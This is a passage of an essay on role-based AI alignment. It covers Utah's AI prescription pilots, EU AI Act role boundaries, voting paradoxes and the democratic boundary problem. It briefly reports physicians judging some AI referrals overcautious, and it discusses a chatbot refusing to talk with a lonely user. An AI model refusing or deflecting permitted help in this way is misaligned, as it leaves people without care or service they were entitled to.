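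TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewal in 720 and referred 280 to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They considered about 87 of the 280 referrals overcautious.

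The 65 cases matter most, because in the third phase most renewals like these would go straight to the pharmacy. Few of them may have been dangerous. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state received no reports of serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months of the pilot, and the disagreements it heard about carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit by then. The 91% agreement rate has a weakness because physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask an important question, it and the physician could both be misled.

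Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced in October 2026. One lets an app from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, whereas Doctronic's system may not write first prescriptions for any drug. This time the company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician the board chooses will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

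### Whether anyone can design these roles

When Zhi-Xuan presented role-based alignment in a 2022 talk, one reader replied that the social sciences are not advanced enough to design roles for AI. The reader cited China, which failed to create the roles and institutions it needed to face the industrialised European powers and went through decades of conflict. The reader considered AI a harder case, because change is faster and AI systems differ from people in ways that make past experience a poor guide. Another reader added that our norms work only because the people who follow them share human habits and limitations.

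Zhi-Xuan told the second reader that for some time AI will mostly help people with existing tasks, where existing laws and norms apply or need only be extended. Zhi-Xuan thought AI systems should enter well-understood and well-governed roles gradually, which would leave time to adjust the norms, but conceded that this depends on a big "if", because a sudden shift to an automated economy would not leave that time.

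This answer makes the task smaller because nobody has to invent a role from nothing. But renewing prescriptions is a very familiar medical role, and Utah's officials and its medical board still disagreed about how to introduce AI into it. Utah also moved from renewals to first prescriptions within a year of signing its agreement with Doctronic, which few people outside the AI industry would call gradual. The state did consult the board the second time, which counts in Zhi-Xuan's favour. The answer helps least with roles that no human has held, such as a companion that talks to millions of people at any hour.

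### Signs that the decision has gone wrong

It is a warning sign when an occupation bars an AI system that would compete with it. Utah's board could only advise, but the 11 members who signed its letter were all physicians or physician assistants, whose work includes renewing prescriptions. They may still be right, since they also know the risks best. It is fairer to judge them by whether they compare the AI with what practitioners do now. The board described every refill as a fresh clinical assessment, whereas Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A study of how Utah's physicians handle renewals would show which description is more accurate.

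An AI system can also enter a role under another name. In its proposal, Doctronic calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks" and asks for lighter regulation of what it considers a lower-risk patient encounter, while several board members called the pilot practising medicine without a licence. In Illinois, the Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so a developer might relabel an AI therapist as a self-help guide. If regulators would allow a conversation under one label and punish it under another, the outcome depends on the label when it should depend on a decision about the role. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name although no person writes them, which makes it look as if a human still holds the role.

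A trial should specify a result that would stop it. Nolla can move to lighter supervision only if its system agrees with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a case that it must refer to a physician. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of that, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Mello worries about "scope creep" at Doctronic, in which a company changes its product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. In its proposal, Doctronic calls prescription refills a starting point and lists initial patient intake and managing chronic conditions as other routine care that its AI could handle.

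## Deciding where one role ends and the next begins

Whether Doctronic's AI would need new permission for patient intake and chronic conditions depends on what its role is. They would be new roles if its role is renewing prescriptions, but part of its existing role if that role is routine care. A regulator can draw the boundary by task, by the developer's intended purpose, by the relationship between the system and its user, or by setting.

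### Four ways to draw the line

Take the student who interrupts her chemistry homework to mention that she has not eaten for two days.

If tasks set the boundary, the tutor's job is to explain chemistry, not to look into the student's health, so it should pass her on to someone else. Tasks are easy to list and check. But if the school has no other system and no counsellor on duty, no available role covers her remark, and nobody helps her even though each role has sensible norms.

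If the boundary follows intended purpose, a role covers what the developer built and sold the system to do. The developer has to write this down, so a regulator can check it before anyone comes to harm. But the developer chooses the wording, and a student may tell the system she is hungry without knowing what purpose its technical documentation states.

A third approach starts from the social relationship an AI system imitates. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that what counts as good behaviour from the system depends on that relationship. It distinguishes four functions a relationship can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others. The two sides may also have different duties, which is why a boss can give orders to an employee but not the other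 way round.

Their main example is a user who tells a chatbot that he feels lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and that they will have to change the subject. This reply looks like a fault if the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it might be a sensible guardrail for a maths tutor or a sales agent, even if it frustrates the user. A boundary based on tasks would give a similar answer, but the relational account also explains why the user would feel let down by the screener and perhaps only embarrassed in front of the tutor.

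The hungry student is a harder case. A human teacher who changed the subject at that point would fail in a duty of care, so the answer depends largely on whether an AI tutor should copy a teacher or something more like a talking textbook. Earp and colleagues don't assume that human norms carry over unchanged. AI systems don't get tired and probably have no conscious experience, and a company shapes the conversation. Relationships also change over time. A student who talks to her tutor every night may start treating it as a friend, even though nobody has changed the software or its paperwork.

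Finally, the boundary can depend on where the system is used. A school could require every AI system on its premises, whether it teaches chemistry or books sports halls, to alert a member of staff when a child seems to be at risk. This would close the gap between roles inside the school, but the rule wouldn't cover a student who uses the same tutor on her own phone at home.

The four approaches can be combined. A school might use tasks to decide what the tutor teaches, and use the setting to require it to hand over emergencies. Somebody still has to choose the combination, and the European Union has already written its choice into law.

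### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. The first is to be a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent assessment. The second is to have a use listed under certain sensitive areas. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these areas include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

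The areas resemble settings, but a system working in one of them is high-risk only if its purpose also matches a use on the list. For example, an AI system that marks exams is high-risk, but a chatbot that tells parents when term starts is not.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For the listed uses, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

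Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use intended by its provider (usually the company that developed it), as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers therefore draw the first boundary, and national authorities supervise them. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), takes the same approach to safety components. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance don't qualify. This spares the makers of harmless products a lot of paperwork, but it gives companies a reason to describe their systems as modestly as possible, as Doctronic did with prescription renewals.

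Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't avoid high-risk status by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote that use.

Customers can also move the boundary. Suppose a school buys a general writing assistant and adapts it to mark exams. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, according to the amended text in *Article 25* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The school would therefore be responsible for a system it didn't build. The original provider would have to give it technical documentation, disclose known limitations and allow access for testing.

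CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that this can require companies with no high-risk products to help others comply, and calls for clearer limits on what they owe. The original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. That seems fair to the provider, but a school that overlooks this restriction and makes the system high-risk anyway takes on all of the duties without getting the documents.

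Human supervision doesn't change a system's classification under the EU draft either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its summary that a person checking the output changes neither the system's purpose nor the area it works in. Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach to therapy, where AI may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The same software could fall on different sides of a role boundary in the two places, because the EU classifies a system by its purpose, while the Illinois rule depends on who makes the decision.

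The Commission also wants to stop companies from splitting one role into several harmless-looking pieces. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they don't pose a significant risk. A recruitment company might try to use this exemption by building separate modules to read CVs, score them and arrange interviews. According to the AI governance company Enzai, the draft would treat these modules as a single system, and any that were exempt on their own would lose the exemption if the whole influences key aspects of the decision. The same would apply to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

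### Bundling tasks can reverse a vote

The Commission combines systems so that companies can't avoid scrutiny. When people vote on which roles to permit, combining tasks can change the result even if nobody is trying to avoid scrutiny.

Suppose five members of a hospital board are deciding whether AI may do triage, diagnosis and prescribing. They can vote on each task separately, or on a single "AI clinician" role that includes all three. In the single vote, each member supports the role if they approve of at least two of the tasks.

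| Member | Triage | Diagnosis | Prescribing | AI clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Fails 2–3 |

The board permits every task when it votes on them separately but rejects them all when it votes on them as a single role, even though no member has changed their mind about any task. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after Moisei Ostrogorski, a critic of political parties, which ask voters to accept positions on many issues as a package.

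A role can also pass when each of its tasks would fail. If every yes and no in the table were swapped, each task would fail by 3 to 2, but the AI clinician would pass by 3 to 2. A company whose tasks are all slightly unpopular might therefore do better by proposing them together.

A board doesn't need to worry about this if at least three quarters of all the individual answers are yes. The single role fails only if more than half of the members oppose it, and each of them has to oppose more than half of the tasks, so more than a quarter of the answers must be no. In the table, 6 of the 15 answers are no, or 40%, so the board is well within the range where bundling matters.

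Separate votes follow the majority on every task, but they can still produce an unfair result when members' views on one task depend on what happens with the others. Suppose three members vote on diagnosis and prescribing. The first wants AI to do only the diagnosing, the second wants it to do only the prescribing, and the third would allow both. The first two think it would be worst for AI to do both, because no human would then catch its mistakes. If each member votes on one task at a time according to their favourite combination, diagnosis and prescribing both pass by 2 to 1, and the board ends up with the combination that two of its three members like least.

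It could vote on whole combinations instead. Two tasks give four combinations and three give eight, enough for majority cycles, and the original board of five has one if its members prefer whichever combination settles more of the tasks their way. Starting from a complete ban, a majority of 3 to 2 wants to add triage, a different majority then wants to add diagnosis, and a third wants to add prescribing. But members 1, 2 and 3 each prefer the ban to allowing all three tasks, because the ban settles two tasks their way and the full role settles only one, so they can vote to return to the ban.

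Separate votes avoid this cycle only because nobody may propose banning all three tasks at once.

### How boundaries make a vote stable

Political scientists call a result of this kind a structure-induced equilibrium. It is stable because institutions restrict which proposals people may compare, and it might not survive if every proposal were allowed. Kenneth Shepsle developed the idea in 1979 to explain why the US House of Representatives doesn't constantly overturn its own decisions. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* (Cox and McCubbins 1993) describes a House that rarely decides anything by pure majority rule. Committees can veto bills within their jurisdictions, and the Speaker controls the agenda.

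Role boundaries could work in the same way. Suppose a clinic's three partners, A, B and C, are deciding how many hours a day an AI system should spend on triage and on prescribing. A wants no AI at all (0,0), B wants six hours of triage and two of prescribing (6,2), and C wants two hours of triage and six of prescribing (2,6). Each partner prefers outcomes closer to their ideal, measured in a straight line.

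If triage and prescribing are separate roles, the partners vote on each number separately. For triage, A, B and C want 0, 6 and 2 hours, and the middle value, 2, wins because A and C would vote against anything more and B and C against anything less. For prescribing they want 0, 2 and 6 hours, so 2 wins again. The result, (2,2), is stable as long as each proposal may change only one of the two numbers.

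Without that restriction, B and C vote for (4,4) over (2,2). A and B then vote for (4.8,1.6) over (4,4), because it is nearer to what each of them wants. Finally, A and C vote for (2,2) over (4.8,1.6), and the clinic is back where it started. Separating the two roles prevents this cycle by keeping (4,4) off the ballot.

The choice of boundary can change the result. Suppose the clinic still holds two separate votes, but one sets the total hours of AI work and the other sets how many more hours go to triage than to prescribing. A wants a total of 0 while B and C both want 8, so the total is 8. A wants a difference of 0, B wants 4 and C wants −4, so the difference is 0. The result is (4,4), which is as stable as the earlier (2,2), even though the partners and their wishes haven't changed.

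### Riker's reply

B and C both prefer (4,4) to (2,2). If they can see what each set of boundaries leads to, they'll vote for the second set, and A will be outvoted on hours even though the vote appears to be about procedure.

William Riker's inheritability argument is that disagreement over outcomes carries over to institutions, so the choice of institutions can be as unstable as the choices made within them. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), he describes institutions as "congealed tastes".

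Two sets of boundaries are not enough to show the instability he had in mind, because once B and C outvote A and the clinic redraws its boundaries, it makes no further change. Adding a third set does show it. Suppose an hour of prescribing costs one unit and an hour of triage costs three. One vote could set the budget, and the other could set how far the clinic departs from a mix of three hours of triage to one of prescribing. A wants to spend 0, B 20 and C 12, so the budget is 12. A and B want no departure from the mix, so there is none. The result is 3.6 hours of triage and 1.2 of prescribing.

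The table shows how far each outcome is from what each partner wants, so lower numbers are better.

| What the two votes settle | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage hours, prescribing hours | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total hours, difference in hours | (4, 4) | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Budget, departure from the mix | (3.6, 1.2) | 3.8 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

B and C prefer the second set of boundaries to the first, A and B prefer the third to the second, and A and C prefer the first to the third. Each set would make the clinic's decisions stable, but majority voting can't determine which set to use.

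The clinic therefore still faces the disagreement, as the middle reading of "aggregation returns" predicts, and it also still faces the cycle. The example shows that drawing role boundaries doesn't by itself get rid of majority cycles, but not that every choice of boundaries will produce one. It assumes that the three partners foresee every outcome exactly, care only about those outcomes, use simple majorities and can call another vote whenever they like. A defender of role-based alignment can question each of these assumptions.

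### Why boundaries last anyway

The last assumption is the least realistic. Changing an institution takes time, negotiation and often money, and people who try and fail may suffer for it. Cox and McCubbins discuss this reply to Riker along with several others.

Suppose each partner in the clinic who supports a change loses a fixed amount, measured in the same units as the distances in the table. B would gain only 0.3 by moving from the second set of boundaries to the third. If the loss is 0.5, B won't support the move, A can't find another ally, and the cycle stops at (4,4). If the loss is 1.2, no change is worth making, so the clinic keeps whichever boundaries it had first.

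So quite small transaction costs can end a cycle, and larger ones protect any arrangement, good or bad. The reply explains why boundaries last, but it doesn't give people who dislike them a reason to accept them. Cox and McCubbins also report a frequent complaint that transaction costs can "explain anything", since someone can say they were high whenever an institution survives and low whenever it changes. The argument needs a measure of those costs that doesn't depend on whether the institution survived.

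Another reply is that people know roughly what the current boundaries produce but are guessing about the alternatives, so people who dislike risk will favour what they have. This seems likely to apply to AI roles, since few people can say what would follow from merging triage and prescribing.

A group could also make its rules hard to change. The House, for instance, can amend its standing rules only by unanimous consent, by first suspending them with a two-thirds majority, or after a report from its Rules Committee. Riker would answer that a determined majority can override such protections, because the constitution lets the House make its own rules. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, accepts much of this. He thinks a self-governing group can't bind itself to its own rules, and describes how a bare majority of the US Senate could get round the two-thirds vote needed to end debate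 on a rule change by declaring that each new Senate starts afresh and may adopt its rules by simple majority.

Yet Shepsle also notes that the Senate has rarely changed its rules. In 1806, while tidying up its rulebook, it removed the procedure that let a majority end a debate, possibly by accident. For the next 111 years, until 1917, a single senator could keep any debate going. This shows that institutions can last a long time even if nobody wanted them in the first place.

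Cox and McCubbins prefer an explanation based on what members stand to lose. House Democrats who wanted to keep their committee seats and seniority had to support their party's decisions on who led the House and its committees, so they had little reason to join a revolt over jurisdictions. A group of hospitals could try something similar by sharing patient data only with members that respect the agreed boundaries between AI roles. This would work only if the data were worth more to a hospital than the tasks it wanted to reassign.

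There are two reasons to expect AI roles to be less stable than Congress. First, as Shepsle acknowledges, technology can upset the conditions that made a set of rules worth keeping. A boundary between triage and diagnosis makes sense when a system can only do triage, but much less sense once an update lets it do both. Second, developers have bargaining power. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, recalls childhood baseball games in which whoever brought the bat and ball could insist on changing the rules. If a hospital depends on one company's AI system, that company can similarly press for different rules by threatening to withdraw it.

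### The general-purpose assistant

Many AI systems don't have a narrow role. Earp and colleagues list some that do, such as medical scribes and tutors, but the same language models also act as life coaches, moral advisers, friends and romantic partners. A general-purpose assistant may fill all of these roles for the same person in one afternoon.

This is a problem for role-based alignment, which is supposed to need less agreement because each role involves only some people. The stakeholders of a role are all the people with a stake in at least one of its tasks:

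S(role) = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ

Here S₁ is the set of people with a stake in the first task, and so on up to Sₖ for the last. Adding a task can make the combined set larger but never smaller. Suppose each task concerned a random 5% of the population. A role with k tasks would then concern an average share of 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% of people for 10 tasks, 92% for 50 and over 99% for 100. Real tasks often concern the same people, so the share would grow more slowly.

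An assistant that can draft both a landlord's eviction letter and the tenant's reply, or write a student's essay and then mark it, affects people almost everywhere, so whoever writes its norms is choosing for nearly the whole population. If everyone affected should have a say, settling the norms of this one role looks a lot like reaching the global agreement that role-based alignment was meant to make unnecessary.

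Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that norms are coarse, which answers part of this. The landlord and the tenant may both want an assistant that is honest with them and does what they ask. The norm against harming others is harder, because people who disagree about housing will also disagree about whether a lawful eviction letter counts as harm. In a narrower role, the standards of an existing job might settle the question. A lawyer's assistant, for example, would normally draft the letter. A general-purpose assistant has no such job, so its stakeholders would have to settle the question themselves. Choosing among norms is a smaller task than choosing among all possible outcomes, but it involves about as many people.

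Another reply is that the assistant should change roles as the conversation changes. It would follow a tutor's norms while it explains chemistry and a health adviser's norms once the student mentions that she hasn't eaten. Each set of norms would then have its own, smaller group of stakeholders. But the model itself would have to detect the change of role in the middle of a conversation, from a few words. The developer who trains the model to do this is in effect drawing the role boundaries, and the stakeholders, unlike the clinic's partners, might not know that there was anything to vote on.

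The European Commission's draft guidelines put pressure on providers to narrow their systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant would have to either accept the duties for high-risk systems or clearly exclude high-risk uses in everything it publishes about the product. This seems a reasonable way to make companies say what their systems are for. But the guidelines are only a draft, and even the final version won't be binding. They also can't reduce what the underlying model is able to do, so a user may still ask a writing assistant for a diagnosis and get one.

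Narrower roles have fewer stakeholders each but create more boundaries. A scheme with one role has no boundaries, while a scheme with 20 roles has up to 190, one for each pair. Any of these boundaries could leave a gap where neither role covers, for example, a student's passing remark that she hasn't eaten.

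## Deciding whose agreement settles a role

Once a school has set the boundaries of its AI tutor's role, it must decide whose agreement or votes will settle the tutor's norms. The groups with a claim to be included want different things from the tutor, so the choice of whom to include may settle the norms before anybody has discussed them. The school could hold a vote on whom to include, but it would first have to decide who may vote on that.

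### The boundary problem

Political theorists call this the democratic boundary problem. A group can't vote until some rule specifies its members, and if people vote on that rule, an earlier rule must have specified who they are. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's complaint that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the problem. Frederick Whelan, who wrote one of the first long treatments of it, concluded in 1983 that democracy can't solve it, because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and the group has to exist first.

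Arrhenius uses the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum on its status could include voters in Northern Ireland, in the whole United Kingdom, or in the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic together. An old-style unionist would accept a vote of the whole United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist would reject it as gerrymandering, even though both could be dedicated democrats.

This difficulty comes before the one Arrow studied, because even a perfect procedure for combining preferences would need somebody to decide whose preferences to include. Arrow asked how to combine the preferences of a fixed list of people, and May's argument for majority voting also starts from a fixed list.

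Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, thinks the usual debate focuses too much on who votes. He separates the constituency (who votes) from the domain (where and to whom decisions apply) and the scope (which issues the group may decide). If two school districts share one AI tutor and only the first sets its norms, the second could get votes, the developer could configure the tutor separately for each district, or the first district could leave certain questions alone. Sometimes one of the last two options is much easier than agreeing on a joint electorate.

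### One norm and three electorates

Suppose a school is considering a norm that would let its AI tutor help with graded coursework. The school has 40 students, and 60 students at other schools compete with them for the same university places. Thirty of the school's own students favour the norm, as do 15 of the students at other schools, perhaps because they hope their own schools will follow.

| Who votes | For | Against | Result |
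|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 30 | 10 | Passes with 75% |
| Everyone equally | 45 | 55 | Fails with 45% |
| Everyone, with insiders' votes counting three times | 105 | 75 | Passes with 58% |

Each row follows from a different principle about who should decide. The all-subjected principle gives a decision to the people who have to live under it, here the school's own students. The all-affected principle gives it to everyone whose interests it affects, so the outsiders get votes too. The third row gives people votes in proportion to their stakes, and assumes that the norm matters three times as much to the insiders because it changes how they learn as well as their chances of a place.

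The result depends heavily on that assumption. If each insider has w votes, the norm passes when 30w + 15 is greater than 10w + 45, that is, when w is above 1.5. Whoever estimates the stakes can therefore settle the question without voting.

The students could vote on which electorate to use, but if they care only about the norm, each electorate will vote to keep itself. The insiders will vote 30 to 10 to keep the outsiders out. The full group will vote 55 to 45 to let them in as equals. If insiders already have triple votes, the group will vote 105 to 75 against changing to equal votes.

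The students have several stable answers and no neutral electorate to choose among them. This problem is not a majority cycle, because the norm can only pass or fail.

People don't always vote this selfishly, though they often do. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that voters have a reason to resist any extension of the franchise, because it dilutes their own votes. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* hoped that people who gained the vote would help others to gain it too, but once the middle classes had the vote, they tended to defend institutions they had attacked before. But in 1918 a parliament elected entirely by men gave some British women the vote. A defender of role-based alignment can reasonably hope that stakeholders will sometimes admit outsiders because it is fair. I expect this more from parents and teachers than from a company that would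 lose money by it.

Admission may also not help the people admitted. Miller notes that a new minority can lose every vote, and that its arrival might even harden the majority against it. In the example, giving outsiders equal votes overturns the norm only if there are more than 40 of them, assuming a quarter still favour it. With 20 outsiders, the norm passes 35 to 25.

### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle is clearly appealing when a group shifts its problems onto outsiders. Arrhenius imagines the United States holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. One site would spread fallout over Americans, the other over Mexicans, and Americans vote overwhelmingly for the second. If existing borders settle who may vote, there is nothing undemocratic about this decision.

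The all-affected principle is hard to limit to a particular set of voters. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who votes, so nobody can use the result to identify the right voters. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, therefore includes everyone who might possibly be affected by any decision the group might possibly take. This gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading and concludes that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for.

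In role-based alignment, this would extend the general-purpose assistant's problem to every role, because even a chemistry tutor's norms would need the agreement of nearly all of humanity.

One way to resist this is to distinguish, as Arrhenius does, between an ideal and a method of making decisions. A utilitarian can believe that happiness is what matters without calculating it before every action, and likewise a democrat can use the all-affected principle to judge institutions without giving everyone a ballot. This defends the principle but doesn't tell a school whom to invite. A narrower version might. *Equity, Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* counts only essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A student's education would qualify and a neighbour's mild irritation presumably wouldn't, although people will disagree about the cases in between.

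A third reply keeps the constituency as it is. *Defining the demos (2012)* argues that democracy is about people acting together, so the important question is what a group may do rather than whom its actions affect. Any group could then govern itself as long as it didn't injure outsiders, but the difficulty becomes how to measure and compensate outsiders' losses.

Miller objects to the principle itself. Candidates for a job have more at stake in the appointment than anyone else, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand fair consideration, but not a vote. Similarly, the school might owe the 60 outsiders an honest assessment of how coursework help would affect their chances, but not a say in its rules.

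### Everyone subjected

Dahl also gave an early version of the all-subjected principle, under which a group should include all adults who are subject to its binding decisions. "Subject" can mean that the group's rules legally bind someone, or that the group can force her to obey. Miller thinks this principle is better than the all-affected principle at explaining why people need a vote, and not just to have their interests considered. Rules that shape a person's life can also be used to dominate her, and a vote gives her some protection.

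Goodin argues that the principle, though it seems narrower, extends almost as far. States now criminalise terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they happen, so they formally subject people all over the world to their laws. Miller replies that a law against something a person might hypothetically do, in a country she has never visited, doesn't shape her life in a way that justifies giving her a vote.

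Role norms complicate this principle because they bind an AI system and affect people through it. A student who dislikes the tutor's refusal to write her essay can use another system, but she can't choose the system that marks her exams. By this principle, she therefore has a stronger claim to a say in the marker's norms than in the tutor's. That seems right, but the principle would ignore the 60 outsiders, who are subject to neither system, however badly the norm damaged their prospects.

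It can also leave out people who plainly belong. Miller imagines a residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings. The association forces nobody to do anything, yet the residents should surely be able to take part.

### Letting the activity decide

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), doubts that any single principle can settle who decides. She separates three questions that are easy to confuse: who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should decide. For an exam, the course teacher should decide, she should take into account what students have covered, and the exam should be neither too easy nor too hard. The students' interests affect how the teacher sets the exam but don't entitle them to help write it.

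On her view, who should decide depends on the values behind an activity and on what is feasible. Democracy is a good answer where it promotes things like equality, stability and respect for rights. Sometimes several answers are acceptable. For example, a whole university department or a small committee could choose a new lecturer, and which is better depends on how large and how divided the department is.

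This reply helps defenders of role-based alignment. They already think each role has its own standards, and if Valentini is right, each role could have its own decision-makers too. For instance, teachers could settle how an AI tutor explains chemistry without anyone first deciding who governs AI in general.

The reply is weaker when people disagree about what an activity is for. If a school exists to educate, teachers have the best claim to set the tutor's norms, but if it exists partly to allocate university places fairly, the 60 outsiders have a claim as well. An AI companion has no established purpose to consult.

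Valentini's discussion of Brexit is useful for AI roles that people already rely on. She lived in Britain as an Italian citizen and had no vote in the 2016 referendum. She minded this more than having no vote in that year's US presidential election, although she thought the American result mattered more. She explains that Britain could easily have included long-term European residents, and that they had moved there on terms the referendum might change without their consent. She admits that the second point is arguable, since every member state had the right to leave. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for two years could make a similar complaint if its developer changed the companion's norms overnight. The complaint would be that the developer had altered an arrangement the user had built part of their life around, so a newcomer with as much at stake couldn't make it.

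Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is an older source of answers. It gives the principal, the person who authorises an agent, the right to control that agent, and it places third parties in a separate category. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think applying this law directly to software would be a mistake, but they want developers to borrow its duties of loyalty. However, an AI assistant's user and developer can both claim to be its principal, and loyalty to one can mean disloyalty to the other.

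### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to what they have at stake in it. On this view, equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as in general elections, and people with nothing at stake get no vote. A decision that concerns only one person is that person's alone to make, which is why they think individual rights and democracy rest on the same idea.

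*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) illustrates the appeal of weighted votes with three people and three proposals. Each person strongly favors a different proposal and slightly opposes the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If each proposal's strongest supporter has more than half the votes on it, all three pass, and everyone gets what matters most to them.

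Weighting can also remove majority cycles. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove this for a rule that sets the weights separately for each pair of options. Write Iᵢ(x) for how well option x serves the interests of person i. Her weight in a vote between x and y is

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

where f is a function that can give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. If everyone votes according to their interests, x beats y exactly when the people who gain from x gain more in total than the others lose. That is the same as saying that x has the higher sum of f(Iᵢ) over everyone. The sums are ordinary numbers, so they can't form a cycle.

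The three schemes for mental health care that produced a cycle earlier show how this works. X would let AI systems act as therapists, Y would let them only assist clinicians, and Z would let them only offer wellness support. The numbers below are invented but fit the original rankings, and f leaves them unchanged.

| Group | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Clinicians | 5 | 6 | 3 |
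| Payers | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 13 |

With one vote for each group, Y beat X by two to one. Now the patients have 9 votes on that pair, against 1 for the clinicians and 2 for the payers, so X wins by 9 to 3. X also beats Z by 8 to 3, and Z beats Y by 4 to 3, so there is no longer a cycle.

It disappeared because somebody compared the patients' stakes with everyone else's, which Arrow excluded and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hoped to avoid. In this example the weighted vote gives the same ranking as total welfare, a measure close to Harsanyi's weighted sum. So a role scheme that distributes votes strictly by stake avoids the impossibility result by bringing back the kind of aggregation that role-based alignment set out to replace.

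Brighouse and Fleurbaey would say that this takes their principle too literally. They offer it as a guideline and don't insist on exact proportions. A rule that gives double votes to people who have to use a system needs only a rough comparison of stakes. They also point out that we often know an issue matters a great deal to someone without knowing which side she is on. This is their answer to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes precisely would already know the best decision and wouldn't need a vote.

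People with a lot of property tend to have a lot at stake, so weighting votes by stakes might give the rich more votes. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca try to prevent this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. An investor in a hundred AI companies would then have to spread her votes thinly. Angell and Huseby reject this and want the weight of each vote to depend only on what the voter has at stake in that decision. They reply that money at stake is not the same as an important interest, and that a billionaire's investment may matter less than a site that a poor community's way of life depends on. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

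Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't think technical experts should have extra votes, because experts can use their knowledge to persuade, and knowing more about medicine doesn't give a doctor the right to represent patients' interests. That counts against giving a licensing board sole charge of an AI clinician merely because its members understand the work. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also give trustees the voting share of people who can't represent themselves. Parents are often the right trustees for children, but in education they already share this role with teachers, administrators and psychologists. A school could divide its students' share of the vote on an AI tutor in a similar way, with older students casting some of it themselves.

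### Developers and the people they ask

Developers currently set most of the norms for the general-purpose assistant. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, each setting out how the company's models should behave. Anthropic's researchers said they wrote their early constitution, from 2022, "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues quote this description, call for a more principled approach, and cite Anthropic's experiment with collective constitutional AI.

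Users who dislike one assistant can choose another, which gives developers a defence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count the right to leave as a form of power, but it protects only the user. A tenant who receives an eviction letter drafted by her landlord's assistant can't replace that assistant with another.

Conitzer and colleagues begin with everyone an AI system will affect, including small children and animals, who would need representatives. Since nobody can consult them all, they suggest drawing a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. In practice, much of the feedback used in AI training has come from workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether more experienced evaluators should count for more.

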